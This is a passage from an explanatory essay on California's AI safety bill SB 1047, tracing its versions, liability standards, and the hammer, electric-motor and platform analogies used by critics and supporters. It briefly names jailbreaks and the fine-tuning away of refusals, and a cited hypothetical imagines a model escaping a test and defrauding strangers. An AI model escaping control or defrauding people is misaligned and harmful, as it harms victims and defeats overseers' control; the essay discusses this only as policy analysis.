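# The hammer and electric-motor analogies in the debate over California's SB 1047

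## What SB 1047 would have made developers answer for

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, aimed to prevent catastrophes such as a weapon built with a model's help that kills large numbers of people, or a cyberattack that does hundreds of millions of dollars of damage to critical infrastructure. In much of the debate, opponents compared an AI model to a hammer or, in a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, to an electric motor. They argued that such things have countless uses and that their makers should not answer for the harmful uses other people choose. Supporters replied that toolmakers do answer for some harms, and that an AI model is not much like a hammer anyway.

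Whether the comparison works depends partly on what the bill would have made developers answer for, which changed a good deal between the spring of 2024 and the end of August.

### Who makes a model and who uses it

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many purposes, most of which its developer did not choose. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains one by running a very large amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing those numbers until the network predicts text well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), a legislative staff analysis of a later bill, calls such models "highly generalizable."

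Three parties are usually involved between the training of a model and a harm that results from its use. The developer trains the model. A product builder turns it into something narrower, such as an assistant that books appointments for a clinic. The user types the request. One company can be both developer and product builder, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a fourth party may download a copy and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data.

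SB 1047 would have put nearly all of its duties on developers. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Ordinary product builders and users would have had no safety duties.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Two Senate policy committees approved it in April with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. It met more opposition in the Assembly, where committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 in early July and 11–3 on August 15. That day, Wiener accepted a large set of amendments, many of them along lines that the AI company Anthropic had suggested. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the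 changes 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, vetoed the bill on September 29, chiefly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people deploy them. Wiener introduced a different bill, SB 53, in 2025.

FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists twelve versions of the bill, so a criticism that is fair to one version can be wrong about another. The two that matter most here are the April 16 text and the final text sent to the governor.

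### Negligence, strict liability, defect, misuse

Both texts lean on ideas from the law of accidents, and so do the hammer and the motor.

*Negligence* is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. If a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist, the shopkeeper pays because a reasonable shopkeeper would have put out a sign. This rule was part of California law long before there were concerns about AI. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed among existing laws a Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill".

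Under *strict liability*, someone can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. In California, for example, a dog's owner generally has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had no reason to expect that it would.

A *defect* is a flaw in a product's manufacture, design or warnings for which the law can hold its maker liable. For example, if the handle of a full kettle comes off because of one bad weld, the manufacturer is usually liable even if the factory was careful.

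*Misuse* is harmful use of a thing by someone other than its maker, in a way the maker didn't intend, such as throwing boiling water from a working kettle at a neighbor. The hammer and motor comparisons are about whether the maker ever shares the blame for misuse.

### The April text: what a model could do

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The definition also included any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained on that scale in 2024. It set no minimum cost.

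Wiener's explanation for the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, was that the largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25, that average performance rises predictably with the amount of computing, and that tests on existing models had turned up warning signs. The threshold was therefore just above the amount used for any known model. Wiener said it was prudent to check models above it, though he did not claim that all of them would be dangerous.

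The central term was "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if people could use it to enable any of these harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more;
- damage on the same scale from a model that, acting autonomously, does something that would be a crime for a human;
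- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A hazardous capability is a property of a model rather than an event, so a developer could come under the heavier duties without anyone having been hurt. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it.

Before training a model, a developer could decide whether it qualified for a "limited duty exemption". To claim one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. One way to do this was to show that the model would be no more capable than some smaller model that plainly lacked such capabilities. The developer then had to certify the basis for its decision, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier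 Model Division.

A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. It could not rely on an exemption that ignored a foreseeable risk. Under the April text, a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model or a recognized standards body had identified it by the time of release.

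A developer without the exemption had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. The developer had to test the model after training. Before release, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using hazardous capabilities to cause critical harms, and it had to hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, again under penalty of perjury.

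The perjury clause alarmed people more than it should have. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that a perjury conviction in California requires a person to state something they know is false. A developer who sincerely but wrongly predicted that a model was safe would not have committed perjury.

By mid-June, amendments had removed many of these provisions. The version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had no limited duty exemption, set a cost threshold of $100 million for newly trained models, and replaced the hazardous capabilities with a list of "critical harms." The bill kept "reasonable assurance" and the Frontier Model Division until August.

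### The final text: what a developer did

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but it could not have changed the dollar threshold except to adjust for inflation.

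A separate rule dealt with people who modify someone else's model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. Anyone who spent less had no such duties, and *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, reads the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for the modified copy. But the clause on fine-tuned copies mentions only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a literal reader could conclude that cheaply altered copies fell outside it. Those copies matter most for misuse, since an estimate published by Brookings says a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

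Unlike a hazardous capability, a critical harm is an actual event. The list of critical harms was similar to the April list but somewhat narrower. A cyberattack counted only if the model conducted it or gave "precise instructions" for it. Autonomous conduct counted only if the model acted with limited human oversight and did something that, if done by a person, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. In every case, a covered model, or a copy derived from one, had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

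The bill does not define "materially enabled", even though a developer's responsibility for misuse would have depended almost entirely on that term. Its supporters broadly agreed on what it meant. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the practical question is whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gave the example of a criminal who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. On this reading, the safe model's developer has not materially enabled the criminal. The reading is sensible, but no court had the chance to adopt it.

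Three exclusions narrowed the term further. Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from public sources other than a covered model. Calvin explained that the words "ordinary person" were chosen deliberately, so that the exclusion would not apply to a model that gathers obscure virology papers and synthesizes them as an expert would to help someone release a bioweapon, even though each paper is public. Harm done by a covered model combined with other software did not count if the model added nothing material to what the software could do. Harm also did not count if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled it.

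The final text also changed the standard of conduct from the spring version's "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary measure in negligence cases. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Brookings describes the change as probably giving up some rigor in return for a standard with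 hundreds of years of precedent.

The bill would also have required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state Attorney General an annual statement of compliance (no longer under penalty of perjury), and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### Who could sue, when, and for how much

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the bill's safety duties. Victims would have gained no new right to sue, but they would have kept any rights they had under other laws.

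The civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The penalty would have applied only from January 1, 2026, and only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. In a disaster of the size the bill was meant to address, damages would probably have far exceeded the penalty, because they would have depended on the harm done rather than the cost of training. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted this liability to customers in exchange for access.

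The April text had the same percentages, calculated on development cost excluding labor. A court could impose the penalty for a violation that had hurt nobody. But it could grant an injunction, meaning an order to stop doing something or, in that version, even to delete the model, only in response to harm or imminent risk. The August version applied the harm condition to penalties instead of injunctions. The claim in Brookings that the Attorney General could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred is therefore correct for fines but too broad overall. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction against a developer that was careless before anything had gone wrong, although, as Calvin notes, California courts grant one only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

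### Three different rules

People who said that SB 1047 would "make developers liable for misuse" could have meant any of three rules.

Under liability for all misuse, the developer pays damages whenever someone does serious harm with its model, no matter how careful the developer was. This extends strict liability to what other people do.

Under liability for carelessness, a developer pays for harm if its failure to take reasonable care contributed to it. The developer can still be liable when someone else's crime was involved, but the crime alone does not make it liable.

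A duty to test and disclose requires the developer to look for dangers and report what it finds. A developer that fails to do so breaks the rule even if no one gets hurt.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a city's water supply. Under liability for all misuse, the developer pays for the damage however careful it was. Under liability for carelessness, a court asks what the developer knew, what it tested and which safeguards it left out. Under a duty to test and disclose, the developer is judged on whether it ran the tests and filed the reports, regardless of the attack.

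| Rule | April 16 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for all misuse | No | No |
| Liability for carelessness | Partly: "reasonable" safeguards and assurance, with fines possible before any harm | Yes: reasonable care, with fines only after harm or at imminent risk |
| Duties to test and disclose | Yes: mostly reports to a state office, under penalty of perjury | Yes: published protocols and audits, with redactions |

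The "No" for April needs some defense. The April text required a protocol giving assurance that safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms," and the developer had to have reasonable grounds for that assurance beforehand. This sounds close to a guarantee, and a developer whose safeguards had just failed would have found it hard to explain why its assurance had been reasonable. But nothing in the text made a developer liable merely because someone had misused its model. Critics in April could fairly complain that the standard was demanding and unfamiliar, and that developers could be fined even if no harm had occurred. Both complaints were out of date by the end of August, and the charge that the bill imposed liability for all misuse was wrong for every version.

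### How to test an argument from analogy

Critics of SB 1047 argued that an AI model is like a hammer in certain ways, and since a hammer's maker does not answer for what people do with it, a model's developer should not either. The argument works only if those similarities are the reason we excuse the hammer maker, and if no difference between the two would remove that excuse. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so neither listing similarities nor replying that a model is not really a hammer settles the question.

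So one lists the shared features and the differences, and asks whether each bears on responsibility. Changing one feature at a time is a good way to find out. Nobody blames a grocer who sells kitchen knives to strangers for a stabbing, but a pharmacist who hands out morphine without asking for a prescription looks careless. Both sell lawful goods with good uses, and in both cases the customer does the harm. Morphine comes in a bottle and knives come in cardboard, but that difference doesn't affect responsibility. The skipped prescription check does, because it would have stopped much of the abuse with almost no effort. If the grocer had an equally easy and effective check on knife buyers and skipped it, the grocer would start to look careless too.

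Hammers, electric motors and AI models share at least three features that could matter to how we judge their makers. They have many uses, most of which the maker never chose. Another person's decision comes between the making and the harm. And most of the uses are good, so a burden on the maker also falls on good uses. Supporters of SB 1047 pointed to four differences: a model can carry out a task by itself, it can supply dangerous skill that the user lacks, it can reach enormous numbers of people, and its developer can foresee and test for particular kinds of harm. We need to test whether each difference matters by asking whether we would judge hammer makers differently if hammers had the same feature.

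Whether a difference between AI models and hammers or motors matters may also depend on the rule. A difference too small to justify holding developers liable for every crime committed with their models could be enough to justify requiring them to run a test. The same is true of similarities. If the hammer analogy were perfect, it would show that developers should not be liable for all misuse, but neither version of SB 1047 would have made them liable for all of it. The analogy would count against duties of care, testing or disclosure only if makers of hammers and motors had no such duties themselves.

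## The critics' case: makers of general-purpose tools should not answer for misuse

Many opponents of SB 1047 argued that makers of general-purpose tools, including AI models, should not answer for what other people do with them. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), a letter by Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, is the fullest statement of this argument. Ng wrote it after the state Senate passed the bill in May 2024, when the text still contained the term "hazardous capability". He objected that this label could make a developer liable if someone used its model to do $500 million of damage, and that no developer can guarantee this never happens.

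Ng's comparison distinguishes technologies, which have many possible uses, from applications, which put a technology to a particular use. An electric motor is a technology, and the blenders, electric cars, dialysis machines and guided bombs built with one are applications. If a law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use of a motor, Ng argued, they would shut down or make motors "so tiny as to be useless for most applications". The law might prevent some guided bombs, but we would also lose blenders, electric cars and dialysis machines. In his view, regulators do better to look at applications, because they can work out what makes a blender safe and can ban some kinds of munitions outright.

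Ng thought that nobody knows how to build a model that people can't adapt to harmful ends, just as nobody knows how to build a motor that can't do harm. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune away its trained refusals, and Ng knew of no defense. Models that stay on the developer's servers are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals. Ng's example was many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that Anthropic researchers had published and that worked on leading models.

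The law in Ng's thought experiment imposes liability for all misuse, which SB 1047 never did. Ng's second complaint, that the bill treated danger as a property of the model, fits the spring text well. That text required developers to assess a model's danger before anyone had built a product with it. If danger exists only in applications, this was a mistake however modest the penalties were.

By the summer, Ng's main complaint had shifted to the bill's vagueness. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (Ng, 2024) still distinguished technology from applications, but most of the letter concerned this newer complaint. Leading researchers disagreed about which harms a model might enable and how to protect against them, so Ng doubted that a small team could certify its answers under penalty of perjury. He also warned that a jury might decide years later, with hindsight, that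 safeguards chosen in good faith had not been "reasonable". This is an objection to liability for carelessness, and it would be just as strong if AI models were nothing like motors.

### Browsers, Mustangs, knives and hammers

Other critics compared models to different objects, some before Ng wrote about motors. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors a comment at the end of April 2024, when the April 16 text was current. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* compares a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser. Howard argued that neither the creator of a browser nor the creator of a model can ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. If the law makes creators liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such tools. He wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses instead, in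 areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made a similar argument that month in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (Ball, 2024). He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. The bill's April text required reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee.

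Ball also made the bank-heist comparison, at the end of a longer example in an *Orange County Register* article. The trade group Chamber of Progress quoted it at length in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In the example, a hacker who writes good code but poor English wants to break into a wastewater plant. He writes the malicious code himself but asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email from the plant's IT director, which he uses to steal passwords. The chatbot's developer can't tell what the email is for, since a security trainer might ask for exactly the same text. Ball wrote that investigating the developer for perjury would be like prosecuting Ford because someone used a Mustang in a bank heist.

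This was a strained reading of the bill. Smaller chatbots that the bill didn't cover could already write a convincing email, so the ability to write one was not a hazardous capability. But the example does show a real difficulty that the Mustang comparison leaves out. Some harmful requests look exactly like innocent ones, so even a careful developer can't tell them apart.

In June, Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), criticized a version of the bill that still referred to hazardous capabilities. He said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) that making developers answer for versions of their models that other people had altered was like making carmakers pay for every accident in a car that its driver had modified. He called models "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases, and wanted "zero liability at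 the model layer". He granted that models might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but said that the methods of attack, such as deepfakes and targeted phishing, were the same as before.

Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, compared AI to a kitchen knife, which can cut an onion or stab a person. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he told the *New York Times* that governments should try to stop people from misusing the knife but shouldn't try to "put an off-switch" on it. The off-switch referred to the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, so Thrun was objecting to a design requirement as well as to liability. Few of the other analogies address the design requirement.

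*SB 1047 is Amended*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, returned to computers after the August amendments. It begins with an imaginary bill from 1984, the year the Macintosh launched, that makes computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm done with their machines. Ball thought everyone would agree that such a law would have made the computer industry worse. By then SB 1047 required reasonable care, so the imaginary bill was much harsher. Ball knew the standard had changed but feared that courts would apply the new one so harshly that it would amount to strict liability, especially for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

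In the same post he said he would change his mind if models became so dangerous that releasing them without mandatory testing was "wildly irresponsible", and companies released them anyway. In that case, he thought, a law like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to reduce the risk. He did not believe these conditions held in August 2024, so his disagreement with the bill's supporters was partly about facts that could change.

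The hammer analogy came late in the debate, from a less prominent writer, Jerry Hildenbrand, a senior editor at the technology site Android Central. In *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better*, a column written after the Assembly passed the final text on August 28, he argued that Apple is not responsible for crimes committed with a MacBook, and that "Stanley is not responsible for assault committed with a hammer." He considered Google, Meta and OpenAI no more responsible for misuse of their AI products, and thought holding them responsible would be as wrong as holding the gunmaker Smith & Wesson responsible for what its customers do.

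Hildenbrand liked parts of the bill, calling mandatory security protections and a way to shut off remote capabilities "great ideas". He also thought AI companies should do their best to stop users from breaking the law, but he objected to holding a company liable when users get around its efforts. Under the final text, though, a company that had done its best would have had a good defense.

### The same claim without an analogy

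In June 2024, the start-up incubator Y Combinator made this case in an open letter signed by about 140 AI start-ups. The signatories wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). They added that developers often can't predict everything people will do with their models.

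In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* that the bill would hold both the wrongdoer and the original developer liable for misuse, although no developer can predict every possible use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill didn't require anyone to predict every use and concerned a short list of very grave harms.

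Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, wrote to Wiener the next day, August 7. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she predicted that developers who faced liability for downstream misuse would stop releasing open-source models, which many smaller companies depended on. She acknowledged that the dangers of open release might one day justify such a precaution but said that current evidence suggested otherwise. Later that month, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill. According to CJR, they argued that developers can't fully control how customers use a model and that the law shouldn't require them to. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in 2026 that they had also called the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

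In its August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks, so a state that wants fewer of these should punish the conduct rather than regulate the technology. The firm also disputed Wiener's claim that the bill would not expand developers' liability. Contracts between developers and users govern most software use, and they often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is a fair point about customers who lose money, but it has little bearing on people harmed by a poisoned reservoir, who never signed a contract.

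Business groups tended to describe the harshest possible version of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) wrote on August 9 that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block "any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm, even when a third party had jailbroken the model. It also listed a duty, removed by amendment in June, to make a safety determination before training. The National Venture Capital Association complained in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (NVCA 2024) that developers would have to prevent any foreseeable harm, including harms "not directly resulting from the model itself".

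Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, talked mostly about the bill's consequences. The Nation (2024) reported that in June he asked whether SB 1047 would end California's technology industry. In a July 12 post reproduced by Fortune (2024), he praised an "excellent argument" by Ng and wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI".

Many of these critics had money at stake. In its letter, a16z cited more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). LeCun worked for a company that published the weights of its leading models, and Howard disclosed his role at Answer.AI. OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z all had registered lobbyists working on the bill (Fortune, 2024). Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety supported the bill, said that venture capitalists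 would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content" (Bloomberg, quoted in Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

The critics' financial interests don't refute the tool argument, but they matter more for the forecasts that liability would make developers leave California or stop publishing model weights. Much of the evidence for those forecasts is what developers and their investors say they would do. They know their own plans best, but they also gain if legislators believe the threat.

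### Four claims inside the argument

The tool argument contains four claims, though critics often presented it as one. The claims rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

One claim is that no maker can rule out misuse:

- People can turn any general-purpose thing to harmful ends, and no maker knows how to prevent this while keeping the thing useful.
- The law should not penalize people for failing to do the impossible.
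- So the law should not penalize a maker merely because someone misused what it made.

Developers can't prevent every harm, which is a good argument against making them liable for all misuse. But they can still take precautions, so the argument has no force against liability for carelessness. No driver can rule out hitting a pedestrian, but we still expect drivers to brake at crossings. Jailbreaks show that safeguards are imperfect, but a critic who thinks developers shouldn't have to install any would have to argue that safeguards stop too little misuse to be worth their cost.

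Another claim is about blame:

- A person who attacks others with a lawful product has freely chosen to do so.
- When someone freely chooses to do harm, that person alone is responsible for it.
- So the attacker should answer for the harm, and the product's maker should not.

The argument depends on the word "alone." Nobody in the debate thought the attacker should get off lightly, but they disagreed about whether someone else could also be responsible. A pharmacist who skips the prescription check, for example, seems to share responsibility when a customer misuses the morphine. Hildenbrand's own view that AI companies ought to do their best to stop illegal use makes the second premise hard to defend. On that view, a company that doesn't bother has also done something wrong, even though the user is guilty.

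The third claim is economic, and Ng's tiny motors illustrate it:

- Makers who had to pay for misuse would withdraw their products or make them much less useful.
- The good that people would lose this way is greater than the harm that the law would prevent.
- A law should not do more harm than good.
- So the law should not make makers pay for misuse.

A small fine for skipping a test would affect developers less than unlimited liability for every crime committed with their models. Ng supported the second premise by noting that good uses of models, like good uses of motors, vastly outnumber harmful ones. That is true, but SB 1047 dealt with rare disasters, and counting uses is not enough to weigh a million well-drafted letters against one attack that kills thousands of people. We need to know how likely the attack is, how large it would be, and how much the law would reduce the risk. The economic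 claim is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer that has published its weights can't monitor users, close accounts or take the model back.

Finally, there is the claim that safety can be judged only in an application:

- How dangerous a general-purpose thing is depends on the product around it and on who uses it.
- The maker of the thing controls neither.
- Duties to judge safety should fall on people who are in a position to judge it.
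- So safety duties should fall on those who build and use applications.

Ng credited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the idea that safety is not a property of models. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the start-up Kentaurus AI, drew the same practical conclusion and told Goldman he would rather legislate on uses such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams.

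This claim has broader implications than the other three. If we can't learn anything about how dangerous a model is by examining it, then even requiring developers to test it is pointless. Someone who believes that misuse can't be prevented and that all the blame belongs to the criminal can still favor mandatory testing. The economic claim is an argument against testing only if tests cost enough to drive developers away. So a critic who wants to reject all of SB 1047, and not only its penalties, has to rely heavily on the claim about applications.

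The comparisons support these claims unequally:

| Comparison | Text it addressed | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, calculator, word processor | April text | No maker can rule out misuse; liability removes useful tools |
| Jobs and Wozniak's computers | April text | No maker can rule out misuse; liability removes useful tools |
| Mustang in a bank heist | Spring text | Blame belongs to the wrongdoer |
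| Electric motor | Text the Senate passed in May | Safety depends on the application; liability removes useful tools |
| Modified car | June text with hazardous capabilities | Blame belongs to the wrongdoer |
| Kitchen knife | Summer debate over the shutdown duty | Blame belongs to the wrongdoer |
| 1984 Macintosh | August amendments | Liability removes useful tools |
| Hammer | Final text | Blame belongs to the wrongdoer |

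Of the two analogies, only the electric motor gives much support to the claim about applications. The hammer analogy doesn't help us judge whether an inspector could find danger in a model before release, because nobody has ever needed to find out what a new hammer can do.

### A finished tool and a part

A hammer is a finished product that goes from the factory to a shop to a customer, who decides how to use it. If the customer hits someone with it, only the maker, the shop and the customer could be blamed, and the customer is by far the most obvious choice.

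A motor is usually a part in another company's product. A blender company, for example, chooses the motor, designs the blade guard, tests the result and sells it. When Ng said that the law should look at applications, he was moving responsibility to that company. Hildenbrand's hammer has no such company between its maker and its user, so he could move responsibility only to the criminal. People who find both comparisons persuasive may not notice that the motor suggests strict rules for whoever builds the final product, while the hammer suggests no safety rules for any business.

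An AI model can be used in another company's application or in its developer's own. When a clinic's software supplier builds an appointment assistant on someone else's model, the model is like an electric motor, and the supplier is well placed to check that the assistant doesn't give dangerous medical advice. But OpenAI made both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, so by Ng's own principle OpenAI should have the duties of an application maker.

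The comparison with a motor is least helpful for the misuse that SB 1047 was about. Someone who wants to build a weapon will use a general chatbot or adapt a downloaded model, rather than buy a product that a respectable company has designed for the purpose. The chatbot's developer is also the application maker. If he adapts a model, he becomes the application maker himself, and regulating the application means regulating a criminal whose plans are already illegal. In that case, the claim about applications adds nothing to the claim that blame belongs to the wrongdoer. Ng would presumably answer that the state can ban guided bombs without regulating motors. It can, and as a16z pointed out, it already bans the worst weapons. The disagreement is about whether such bans are enough when a model, unlike a motor, supplies much of the skill needed to build the weapon.

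### Electricity, telephones and a miraculous spring

In April 2025, after the veto, Ball published a more developed version of the argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He compared AI to what he called platform technologies, services on which nearly everything else in an economy depends, such as electricity, telephone networks, the internet and, in an earlier era, railroads. According to Ball, all their providers have had significant or near-total protection from tort liability for misuse, meaning protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing the service.

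Ball distinguishes a provider's own conduct from its customers'. A power company can be liable if it neglects its transmission lines and they start a fire, but nobody sues it because a customer used electricity to commit a crime. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by telephone, the victims can't recover their money from the phone company. Ball wanted to limit suits over what customers do, but he would let people sue an AI developer whose model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, since no customer was involved.

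Ball argued that the protection exists because these technologies have practically unlimited uses. A provider that had to pay for all their misuse would in effect be paying for the harms of civilization, which no company could afford. In his parable, humans are still basically apes when one of them finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. She fences it off and sells the water. Ball wrote that if we want there to be "a cognition industry for very long", she should not be liable for everything that everyone does with human intelligence from then on.

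The comparison with platforms is better than the hammer in one respect, because a phone company and the developer of a hosted model both provide a continuing service to millions of people, while a hammer maker loses touch with its product once it is sold. But a model can compose a fraudster's words, which a phone company only transmits. The parable also leaves out precautions the spring's owner could take. We can test it, as with the grocer and the pharmacist, by changing one feature. Suppose she could cheaply treat the water so that it gave no help with making poisons, and she didn't bother. Most of us would then blame her for some of the poisonings, though still not for everything that intelligent apes do. The parable is an argument against liability for all misuse, but not against liability for carelessness.

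Ball replied that carelessness is too hard to define for something as general as intelligence. Negligence depends on which harms a company could reasonably have foreseen. A railroad can do only a limited range of damage, but intelligence is involved in everything people do, so Ball found it hard to say what a developer of human-level AI could *not* foresee. Li and Y Combinator had objected that developers can't foresee enough. Both complaints can be true, because a developer may know that some users will attempt fraud without knowing which requests are part of a fraud, but they call for different remedies. A legislature can help with Ball's complaint by listing the few harms that count, as SB 1047 did.

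He also raised practical objections:

- Developers can always protect a closed model better than an open one, so courts might find every open-weight release careless. SB 1047 called for comparison with similar developers but didn't settle whether closed ones counted as similar.
- Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up had built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it was hardly to blame.
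- Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first real standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them, and one bad ruling could set the industry back by months.

Ball conceded that platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, and that their protection from lawsuits reflects a judgment that statutes and regulators can handle misuse better. That reasoning supports replacing lawsuits with regulation, not doing without both. SB 1047 was partly a regulatory statute that would have required developers to test and disclose, and it would have given victims no new right to sue. Ball's objection applies to the part that would have let the Attorney General seek damages from a developer that had failed to take reasonable care, since a court would have had to decide what reasonable care was.

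Ball also gave up the idea that punishing users is enough. If AI agents could commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to chase each one while the developer had little or no duty to prevent them. He called it "fundamentally unjust" to leave all of that burden to the government and the taxpayer. He listed precautions that only the developer could take primary responsibility for, including monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to jailbreak. He still wanted to protect developers from lawsuits over customer misuse, but only if they met the safety standards of a licensed private body. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection.

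## The supporters' case: the bill asked for care, and toolmakers already owe it

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that critics who made the tool argument were opposing a rule nobody had proposed. On May 20, the day before the Senate passed the bill, Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, pointed out that California's Civil Code already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. If a model of any size does harm, the victims can sue its developer without SB 1047, though they might lose because the law on AI is new and unsettled.

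Wiener also listed harsher rules that prominent people in AI had promoted but he had left out of the bill: automatic liability for any damage a model causes, a state license before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue. The bill required developers to look for a few catastrophic dangers and take reasonable steps to reduce them. He wrote that reducing the risk to zero "would be impossible", and Ng thought so too.

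### The engine maker and the crash

Wiener answered the motor comparison in a July interview with Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at the news site Vox. Piper remarked that some objections seemed to come from misunderstanding accident law, such as the complaint that the bill would be like making engine makers liable for car crashes. "And they are," Wiener replied. If something about an engine's design contributed to a crash, the victims can sue its maker, but they have to prove negligence.

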